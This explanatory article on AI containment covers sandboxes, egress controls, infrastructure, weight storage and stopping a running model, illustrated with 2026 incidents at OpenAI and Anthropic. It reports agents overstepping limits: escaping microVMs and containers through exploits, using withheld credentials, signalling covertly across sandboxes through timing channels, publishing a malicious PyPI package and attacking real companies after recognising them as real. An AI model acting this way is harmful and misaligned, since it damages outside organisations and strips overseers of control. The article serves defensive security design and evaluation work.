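# Layers of AI containment: sandbox, network, internal infrastructure, model weights and operation outside the developer's control

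## The five boundaries around an AI model

In AI security, containment means the technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Developers also train their models to behave well and filter their answers, but containment has to hold when those measures fail. It matters most for agents, which are models connected to a program that lets them use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. When an agent goes wrong, it may delete files or log in to somebody else's server, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

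Containment failed several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a mistake in setting up a test environment.

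A developer keeps a model behind several separate boundaries, and a failure at one is weak evidence about the others. Five matter here: the sandbox where an agent's code runs, the network controls around it, the developer's internal infrastructure, the storage of the model's weights, and the developer's power to stop a model that is running somewhere else. The physical locations of an agent's parts help explain why these boundaries are separate.

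### Where the parts of an agent sit

Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and it usually happens on dedicated servers. An inference server only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open files or install programs for an agent. The agent also needs a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that runs the code the agent writes, and a harness, which is a program that passes messages between the server and the sandbox.

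Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 engineering post about a service that runs agents for customers, describes this arrangement in detail. The harness calls Claude. When Claude's reply includes a tool request, the harness sends the tool's name and input to the sandbox, which returns a string of text. The session, a log of everything that has happened, is kept outside both the harness and the sandbox. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports an error to Claude and can start a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

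According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Claude can begin work before a sandbox exists. Anthropic found that once sessions no longer had to wait for a container (a lightweight kind of sandbox), the median delay before the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the delay at the slow end, the 95th percentile, fell by over 90%.

The sandbox holds code that the model wrote, not the model itself. If that code breaks out, it reaches another machine, but the weights stay on the inference servers. The agent still depends on those servers, so cutting the connection between the harness and the model stops new instructions from reaching the escaped code, though the code may finish what it was doing.

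An escape puts at risk whatever lies near the sandbox, which depends on the design. Anthropic's first version kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, together with the credentials the agent needed. Code written by the model therefore ran alongside passwords and access tokens, and anyone who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. In the later design, the tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them and calls the outside service, so the model's code can use the service without handling the tokens.

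The sandbox can also be on the user's own computer while the weights are in a data centre. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on that computer under limits on file and network access that the user manages. Some testers also put the harness inside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs a connection to the model's API, the interface through which programs send the model requests. Anthropic advises testers to permit that one connection by default and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

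### One harmless command

Suppose an agent has to draw a chart and the sandbox lacks the plotting library. The harness sends the conversation so far to the inference server, where the model produces a few lines of text, including a command to install the library. This text has no effect until the harness detects the command and passes it to the sandbox, which runs it.

When the installer needs a file from outside the sandbox, its request goes through the network controls, which govern egress, the traffic leaving an environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the sandboxes in its research environment were not supposed to contact public package libraries directly. They got packages from an internal mirror, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself, which reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. Some tasks could also access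 web pages through a central cache with its own rules, while others had neither tools nor internet access.

The mirror either has the package already or fetches it from the public internet. It sends the file to the sandbox, where the installer unpacks it and reports success to the harness, which passes the message to the model. The weights have not moved, and the agent has crossed no boundary. But the installation has involved the sandbox, the network controls and a piece of internal infrastructure, and it has used a service with wider access than the sandbox. Security engineers call such an indirect route out a transitive path, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack used this one to reach the internet.

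### What each boundary protects

The table shows the asset each boundary protects and the event that counts as crossing it. The last column lists the conclusions that readers most often draw too quickly.

| Boundary | What it protects | What counts as crossing it | What a crossing does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The host machine and the other systems outside the environment where the agent's code runs | Code from the sandbox reads, changes or runs on a system that the sandbox should wall off | That the agent has internet access, or that the weights have moved |
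| Network controls | Outside systems from the agent, and the developer's data from leaving | Traffic reaches a destination that the operators did not mean to allow | That the agent broke out of its sandbox or entered internal systems |
| Internal infrastructure | The developer's clusters, shared services, credentials and administrative systems | Someone or something uses these beyond what the operators granted | That the weights were within reach, or that anything left the company |
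| Weight storage | The files that make up the model | A copy of the weights leaves the developer's control | That a model took part, or that anybody is running the copy |
| The developer's power to stop the model | The ability to halt the model or agent | The model or agent keeps running where its developer cannot stop it | That the model copied itself there: a person may have stolen or installed it |

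Crossing the fourth boundary is called weight exfiltration, regardless of who copies the weights out. It is called self-exfiltration when the model copies out its own weights. The fifth boundary is crossed when a copy of the model keeps running outside the developer's control, which is called persistent external operation. This boundary is less familiar because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers. On July 25, for example, OpenAI stopped all training and inference connected with the research model behind most of the July activity. A developer can't do this to a copy on someone else's machines. Such a copy needs suitable hardware as well as the weights, and someone or something has to keep it running.

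### Why the boundaries are not a ladder

A table of the boundaries would run from a sandbox escape at the bottom to a runaway model at the top. A model can cross a higher boundary without crossing the ones below it, and crossing a lower boundary does not necessarily lead to crossing a higher one.

A thief with a stolen password for the storage system can copy a model's weights without breaching a sandbox, even when the model isn't running. This is why Anthropic, when it tightened its security in 2026, reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Restricting these accounts and improving sandboxes are separate protections, and neither strengthens the other.

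An agent can likewise reach the internet without entering the developer's internal systems. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, Claude was running in an outside evaluator's sandbox, and someone had left the sandbox's internet access open. Claude reached the public internet directly from there, without using Anthropic's infrastructure.

Control of one layer also does not give an agent control of the next. On July 9 an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked the connection. The agent needed a separate exploit, against the package service, to get online. The same models crossed several boundaries that month by different routes, and OpenAI concluded that its agents' attacks on the company's internal infrastructure contributed nothing to the chain of events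 that led to Hugging Face.

The boundaries are not fully independent. The package service was part of the internal infrastructure and also a gap in the network controls, so a single flaw in it could affect both. Credentials also link boundaries, because a password found behind one may give access through another. OpenAI concluded that each security aim needs several overlapping controls that do not rely on one another, which its research environment had lacked.

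### Escape, misconfiguration and sanctioned access

An agent can cross the same boundary in different ways. Three disclosures between July 21 and August 4, 2026 together provide one example of each.

An escape occurs when an agent finds and exploits a flaw in a boundary, as OpenAI's agents did with previously unknown software flaws. In a sandbox escape, the flaw is in the sandbox, and the agent uses it to reach systems that the sandbox should wall off.

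Anthropic's three incidents happened because a human configuration error had left the boundary open, so the models, in the company's words, "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". The evaluators had also told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real, and it now asks testers to phrase such limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact that may turn out to be false.

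The August 4 disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had opened the network boundary themselves, so no technical boundary failed, but the model did not use its access as they had expected.

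These cases need different remedies. After an escape, developers repair the flaw and harden the boundary. They guard against misconfiguration by checking before each run that the boundary is closed. Neither step helps when a model misuses access that the operators meant to give, which calls for a clear statement of what is in scope and a monitor that can stop the run. An escape also demonstrates skill, whereas crossing a boundary left open by mistake takes very little. What the model does after crossing it may still reveal a good deal about its training.

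Misconfigurations may well be a more common problem than models breaking out of a sandbox. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, covering only runs that used its standard sandbox tooling. It found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden external resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to the compromise of an outside system. This evidence comes from one company's review of its own records.

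Agents can use both issued credentials and exploits in a single episode. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the package service so that they could install software. The agents used those credentials to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any flaw, and used exploits against the same service to get online.

### Who crosses

Three kinds of actor can cross a boundary: outsiders, insiders and the model itself. Outsiders, such as criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, have no legitimate access. Insiders have legitimate access and abuse it. The model acts through the tools its developer gave it. Anthropic treats the theft of weights as the long-standing risk and adds two newer ones: its own models hacking their way out of its systems, and attackers using its models or other companies' models against it.

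These categories overlap. An outsider can act through a model by prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In Anthropic's old single-container design, an injected instruction could expose credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An agent that does routine engineering inside a company also holds accounts and permissions much as an employee does, so it reaches the storage system as an insider, and controls that look only for intruders will miss it.

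### Tests with reduced safeguards

All three of the summer's disclosures concerned models under test, and in each the testers had deliberately switched off some protections. Released models come with classifiers, filters that check requests and answers in real time and block, for instance, the writing of malware. If a tester left these on and asked the model to attack a system, they would block the attempt and lower the model's score. Testers switch them off to measure what the model itself can do, because a thief who had the weights could run it without the filters.

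Developers therefore test models without the filters and monitors used in released products. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of companies' policies by the research organisation METR, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the elements these policies share. Test results affect which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold may not be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A test that understated Astra's skill would have led to weaker containment.

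Developers therefore have to rely more on containment at a time when the risks are higher. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and inventive probing, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will appear.

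For the same reason, an incident in testing is a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same thing. After July, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked surrounding infrastructure during such a test. Adding the harness and standing instructions of its released products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI described part of this work as preliminary, and the figure applies to one kind of test.

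Some safeguards can stay on during a test without distorting its results. A hacking test is pointless if a filter blocks all exploit-writing, but it still works with a monitor that ends the run when the model leaves the test environment. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use this kind of monitoring.

Many of these tests are modelled on capture the flag, a contest for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a system with a known weakness. Whoever submits the right string has presumably broken in. The format suits automated testing because a program can check the answer immediately. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes early scores of 157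 tasks solved for Claude Mythos Preview, 120 for GPT-5.5 and fewer than 15 for most other models.

A correct flag proves only that the agent has the string, which it may have found somewhere else. The published version of ExploitGym also checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability, but the version that OpenAI ran internally did not. Some tasks may have no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that keeps trying an unsolvable task has a strong incentive to look for the answer outside the test. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm before they start that each challenge can be solved.

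## The sandbox where an agent's code runs

An agent that cannot solve a task as intended may start to probe the machine it runs on. How far it gets depends first on the sandbox, and sandboxes vary greatly in strength. Unlike the five boundaries around a model, the types of sandbox can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. Course slides from UT Austin present isolation this way, with each type harder to escape than the one before.

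### Types of isolation

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs request these resources through system calls. The main types of sandbox differ in which system calls the agent's code can make and which kernel handles them.

The weakest arrangement is to run the agent's code as an ordinary process. The kernel keeps it out of other programs' memory and away from protected system files. But the code has the same permissions as the user who started it, so it can read that user's documents, saved passwords and login keys without exploiting a flaw. To take over the rest of the machine, it has to exploit one to raise its privileges.

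A Linux container hides the machine's other processes, files and networks from the code inside it, caps that code's use of processor time and memory, and can block selected system calls. But containers still use the host's kernel. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI infrastructure engineer who explained how to build agent sandboxes in the talk *From fork() to Fleet* (2026), said in remarks reported by The Stack that a successful attack on the shared kernel could expose the machine underneath. Containers also fail through bad settings, for example when an operator gives a container too many privileges.

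A filtered kernel adds a layer between the agent's code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, which intercepts many system calls before they reach the host's kernel. This makes a direct attack on that kernel harder, because an attacker might first have to compromise gVisor and then find a second flaw that leads from there to the host.

OpenAI chose microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines. Each microVM has its own guest kernel, and the processor helps separate the microVM from the host. An agent that takes over the guest kernel controls only the guest. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines or in the host kernel's support for them. The guests still share the physical hardware, which can leak information from one to another.

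Ordinary virtual machines also have their own kernels, but they have many more features, and each adds code that may contain a flaw. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the researcher counts three escapes.

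The first is debatable. The agent built an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, but it crashed the host instead of taking control. After the researcher updated the kernel, the agent combined two flaws in a networking library that had not been fixed in that version of Linux. The researcher then rebuilt the virtualisation software from the newest source code. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and chained three previously unknown flaws with one that kernel developers had already fixed. The agent had started outside the virtual machine, with a login to it, so it may have known more about the host than an agent confined inside would.

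The researcher also ran the agent against Firecracker, a microVM program designed to expose as little code as possible to attackers. The agent crashed the machine but did not escape, though the researcher thought it might have with more time. On October 5, Antipov (2026) reported in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that the cloud company Vercel had confirmed a full escape from a guest machine to administrator control of the host, a month after Firecracker withstood a similar test.

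### Four outcomes that people call escape

People use the word "escape" for at least four outcomes, which differ in what the agent has gained.

An agent with full control inside its own container often hasn't crossed any boundary, because operators expect it to run code there and may give it administrator rights from the start.

Control of the host machine is much more serious and is the clearest case of a sandbox escape. The agent's code can then read files or run programs on the host, and it may be able to interfere with any other sandboxes there.

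Agents may also contact each other without leaving their own sandboxes. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studied the transcripts. Through such contact, a discovery by one agent can help all the others.

Whether an agent can reach the internet depends mainly on the network controls, and it can get online even when the sandbox is intact. On July 29 the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models go online during a hacking exercise. One model attacked a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's, and it did not need a flaw in the sandbox to do so.

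### How often agents get out of containers

The most systematic evidence concerns control of the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In each task, the researchers put an agent in a container to which they had deliberately added a known weakness. Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container software and its settings, and six involve the kernel.

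The agent had to read a flag stored on the host, outside the container. The host was itself a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox. The researchers told the agent that it was in a container and should get out, but not which weakness to look for. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

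| Model | Successful attempts, all tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

The larger models did well on the two easiest levels, which a security professional would finish in under half an hour. Many of these tasks reproduce common mistakes in setting up containers. At the middle level, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so a failure on a small budget is poor evidence that an agent cannot escape the sandbox. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

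GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, perhaps as much because it was unwilling as because it lacked skill. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before the budget ran out. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, though they couldn't see the training details.

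These scores were out of date within about two months. The researchers tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the model's own exploit had crashed the sandbox. The bigger budget probably explains part of the improvement, but the public tasks are now too easy to measure how much the next model improves.

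The benchmark measures whether an agent can find and use a weakness known to exist. Nobody was monitoring the containers, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as the chance of a break-in at a well-defended company. While they were developing the tasks, models found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login details the researchers had mistakenly left in the outer virtual machine. Operators less careful than these specialists are likely to leave similar gaps.

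Operators need a different kind of test to check their own sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes SandboxEval, which checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum sandbox, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

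### OpenAI's attack on its own virtual machines

SandboxEscapeBench doesn't cover flaws in virtual machines or leaks through hardware. OpenAI tested both in a campaign whose results it published on October 23, 2026. It had paused training of its strongest models in September, after an agent gained limited internet access, and then set AI agents to attack its research environments. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026). OpenAI gave the attacking agents source code, configuration files and information about vulnerabilities, which an ordinary agent in training would probably lack.

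The agents found ways out of the hardened microVMs and ran code on the host. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) quotes OpenAI's post on a separate test, in which an agent got past the network controls through an internal service. The two results don't show a single route from the sandbox to the internet, because OpenAI began the second test by assuming that the agent already controlled the host, to find out whether the next boundary would hold if the first failed.

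An escape found in such a campaign proves that a flaw existed, and OpenAI could then fix it. It doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would find the same flaw. The agents in the campaign also discovered a critical flaw in a widely used compression library, and the library's developers and several affected projects have since released patches.

OpenAI also tested isolation between tasks. It asked agents in separate microVMs to exchange made-up secrets without a network connection or a shared file they could write to. They succeeded by using a timing side channel, which encodes information in small differences in how long an operation takes, through the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. According to Huxiu, agents in other tests used the timing of a shared storage device and a shared cache of web certificates.

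None of these channels required control of the host. A microVM has its own kernel but shares a processor, so better virtualisation software alone may not close them. They were slow and required both agents to cooperate and agree on a code, so they are a poor way to steal large files from an unwilling neighbour. They matter more where operators rely on two agents being unable to coordinate, such as when one checks the other's work.

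OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with stronger controls and has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own sandboxes.

### What Anthropic's transcripts can establish

Anthropic's August review of its transcripts found misconfigurations but no break of its standard sandbox. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI ordered its agents to break out and helped them do it, while Anthropic searched the records of evaluations run for many other purposes. A sandbox can survive such evaluations because it is strong or because few agents attacked it hard, and transcripts alone are not enough to tell which. The misconfigurations are firmer evidence, since they show that models will use a gap when somebody leaves one.

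Despite the clean result, Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and had pre-release models attack its virtualisation software. It also built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic now wants outside evaluators to test a sandbox with the same model they are about to put in it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluators tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This test can catch both software flaws and careless settings before the model starts trying to score well on the evaluation.

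### Escapes on request and escapes unasked

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox when asked to shows that it can. If it breaks out unasked, it also shows how the model behaves when something blocks its goal. Developers can schedule tests of whether an agent can escape, but they often discover unrequested escapes by accident.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about testing published with the model in April 2026, describes an attempt to escape a sandbox. A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and it emailed the researcher.

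The model had been asked to do all of this. It then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, which Anthropic called a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, so the model itself did not get loose. Anthropic added in a footnote that the model had shown no ability to access those weights or reach any internal systems.

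The system card also describes cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview, without being asked to escape, searched low-level process data for credentials, tried to get around sandboxing or tried to raise their own permissions. Several times they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging and source-control services. Occasionally they did so after the harness had explicitly warned them not to work around an obstacle. Anthropic was fairly confident that the models were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal, and it considered the final version greatly improved.

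Such behaviour is older than the 2026 models. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, one of its early reasoning models, describes a well-known case, which Marchand and colleagues summarise. During a capture-the-flag test, o1 scanned the network and found that someone had left a container-management interface open on the test host. It used the interface to start containers and read protected files. Because of this misconfiguration, the model did not need to discover a new software flaw. Agents can now do much more when operators have left nothing open. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke out through previously unknown flaws without being asked to.

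Persistence seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI noted that one model, built to pursue a goal over a long period, often kept trying when it met a sandbox restriction, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Its predecessors would stop and return to the user. One example came from a benchmark unrelated to hacking, for training a small language model in as few steps as possible.

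Training can also reward the habit directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that the agents in one training run gradually learned to search their surroundings for weaknesses and use them. To test a similar explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then put it through simulated security incidents. This model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems beyond it. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated all the tools, so the experiment measured the trained model's inclination to escape, not whether a real sandbox would have held.

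### Can a sandbox hold an agent that needs tools?

One objection to all these efforts is that a sandbox needs openings to be useful, and every opening is also a possible way out. Trail of Bits made this point about virtual machines, where the user wants to see the screen, move files in and out and usually allow some network access. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July was an opening of this kind.

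The objection confuses isolation, which determines whether code can escape the sandbox, with permission, which determines what the operators deliberately let through. Operators can set the two separately. For example, they can permit an agent in a strongly isolated microVM to fetch pages from one website without giving it access to the host's files.

METR builds this separation into Hawk, its system for running evaluations. An operator can choose strict isolation and still allow access to the whole internet or only to named sites. Using a graphics processor, or web search run by the model's provider, requires a further explicit exception. In August, OpenAI also listed workload isolation and network isolation as separate requirements. It said it aimed to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough, by itself, to give access to the internet or other internal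 networks.

Permission checks also fit naturally between the model's tool request and the code that carries it out. That code can reject the request or, as AI Engineer describes in its guide to sandboxes, narrow it so that the program reads one specified file, contacts no outside address and returns one specified result.

A tool that an agent is permitted to use is itself software, with its own flaws and access, so an agent that can use the tool can also try to attack it. Operators have to consider what each tool can access as well as its purpose. If they cannot make a tool safe enough, they can remove it, as OpenAI has done by running frontier training without live internet access.

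Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can run and starting each job in a fresh environment, along with minimal privileges, logging and active monitoring. A one-hour limit would probably have prevented the last of its three escapes, which took the agent many hours. It might not have prevented the first exploit, which crashed the host after about an hour.

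## Network controls and how agents reach the internet

Code in a microVM cannot easily access the host, but it can send an ordinary web request, which the virtual machine will pass on. Network controls determine whether that request reaches its destination. In 2026, agents reached the internet through connections left open by mistake, connections that testers had opened on purpose and, in September, a gap in OpenAI's filtering of name lookups.

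### How operators control egress

Egress controls are safer when they block all outgoing traffic by default and allow only specific exceptions. If they instead allow everything except known dangers, an agent can use any destination the operator forgot to block. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026.

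The exceptions form an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A firewall can enforce a simple allowlist by checking the numerical address each piece of traffic is going to. This check is coarse because many unrelated websites can share one address, and a site where an agent reads documentation may also let visitors publish files or send messages.

A proxy gives finer control. The sandbox can reach the outside only through the proxy, which compares each request with the operator's policy and then either makes the connection itself or refuses. It may check the name of the site, the type of request and even the content, depending on how much of the traffic it can read. For example, an operator could let an agent read pages on a site but not upload anything to it.

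An internal package mirror reduces the number of exceptions an operator needs. The operator can fill the mirror in advance or let it fetch packages on request. Fetching on request is more convenient, but it leaves the mirror with a live internet connection.

Name lookup is a route out of the network that is easier to overlook. Before a program can connect to a website, it has to turn the site's name into a numerical address, using the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries other servers, which may be anywhere on the internet. The lookup can therefore send a small message out of the network even when the firewall would block the connection that was meant to follow. To prevent this, an operator can limit the resolver to approved names or cut it off from outside servers altogether.

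If these rules run on the machine that hosts the sandbox, an agent that takes over the host may be able to switch them off. Careful operators therefore put a second firewall on separate equipment, which the host cannot reconfigure. A barrier of this kind stopped OpenAI's agent on July 9, after it gained control of its host. Operators can also cap how much data may leave, which matters mostly for files as large as model weights.

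### Why a ban on direct access is not enough

A sandboxed agent is offline only if it has no path to the internet, either directly or through a chain of systems that can each send requests to the next. A rule against direct access blocks only the direct path. A single permitted service with its own internet connection is enough to create an indirect one.

A chain of arrows gives an agent access only if the service in the middle passes on something the agent chooses. To browse the web rather than just leak data, the agent also needs a reply to come back. A mirror that fetches only approved packages passes on very little. Sometimes an agent needs a software flaw to get more out of such a service, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service in July. In other cases the service works as intended. For example, Anthropic has found Claude using URL shorteners, which redirect a visitor from one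 web address to another, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

Transitive paths, in which an agent reaches other systems through a service it is allowed to contact, are easy to miss because each set of rules looks correct on its own. The person configuring the sandbox sees a permitted internal address, while the person running the service sees a request from an authorized machine. Operators have to work out what each permitted service can contact and remove any access the agent's task doesn't need. They can also have an agent look for a way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI did in October.

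### Red Hat's test of the two kinds of control

Red Hat published a small experiment in July 2026 that shows how little isolation and egress control overlap. The company sells the platform it ran the test on and the virtual-machine isolation it tested, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that customers need both layers.

Red Hat set up three copies of the same coding agent, all running the same model. One ran in a lightweight virtual machine with no filter on outgoing traffic. Another ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, a sandboxing tool from NVIDIA whose proxy allowed connections only to the inference server. The third had both protections. Red Hat then tried two attacks on each copy. The first aimed to send the agent's secrets, such as API keys, to a server standing in for an attacker's. The second tried to use a known flaw in the Linux kernel to change data that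 other containers on the same machine would read.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | Egress policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Breaking out through the kernel | Contained | Other containers affected | Contained |

The virtual machine did not stop the leak, because sending data over an open connection is normal behaviour for a program. The kernel attack involved no network traffic, so the egress policy did not stop it. Red Hat also points out that the proxy shared a kernel with the code it was restricting. An attacker who can alter memory through the kernel might be able to alter the proxy too, which is a good reason for the second firewall outside the host.

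Red Hat ran the command that sends out the secrets itself, rather than waiting for a model to fall for a prompt injection, so its experiment tested the proxy and not how often agents get fooled. It tried one attack of each kind, and neither targeted the virtualisation software, which the agents described in the previous section have broken several times. The policy was also unusually easy to enforce because it permitted only one destination, which had no reason to relay anything. The experiment therefore didn't test for transitive paths, which a working agent with a package mirror and a resolver would have.

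### Connections left open at Irregular

Egress rules only help if they are switched on. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gone online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six took place in or around an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing firm. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection live, although the prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access.

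Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, and the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The three models came across real systems and attacked them with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They responded differently to signs that the targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, accounts for four of the runs. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company and broke in, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it did not stop. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

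Claude Mythos 5 found instructions inside its exercise telling employees of a made-up company to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number so it could register an email address, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

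Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was fake, because the systems gave the year as 2026 and it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the identity of websites it visited.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine it had compromised belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

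Six runs out of 141,006 can't serve as a failure rate, because the total combines runs in which Claude had an open connection and an obstacle with runs in which it had no reason to leave the exercise. The search was also incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the count to seven runs. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

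The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic published its account in July, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs in real time.

The same kind of mistake at the same firm led an OpenAI model to attack a real website, as mentioned in the previous section. OpenAI says that testers had told its models they were offline, and that the attacking model seems to have found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on August 4, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

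The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts breaches at three AI labs through this vendor and calls them a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That seems right about the open connection. When several developers rent the same test environment, one wrong setting exposes them all, and they can't fix it by working on their own clusters. Anthropic's spring security effort had covered its own infrastructure but, by its own account, missed evaluations, especially those run with outside firms.

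### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had been asked to break into something and told that nothing around it was real, so Claude had roughly followed its instructions under a false belief. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

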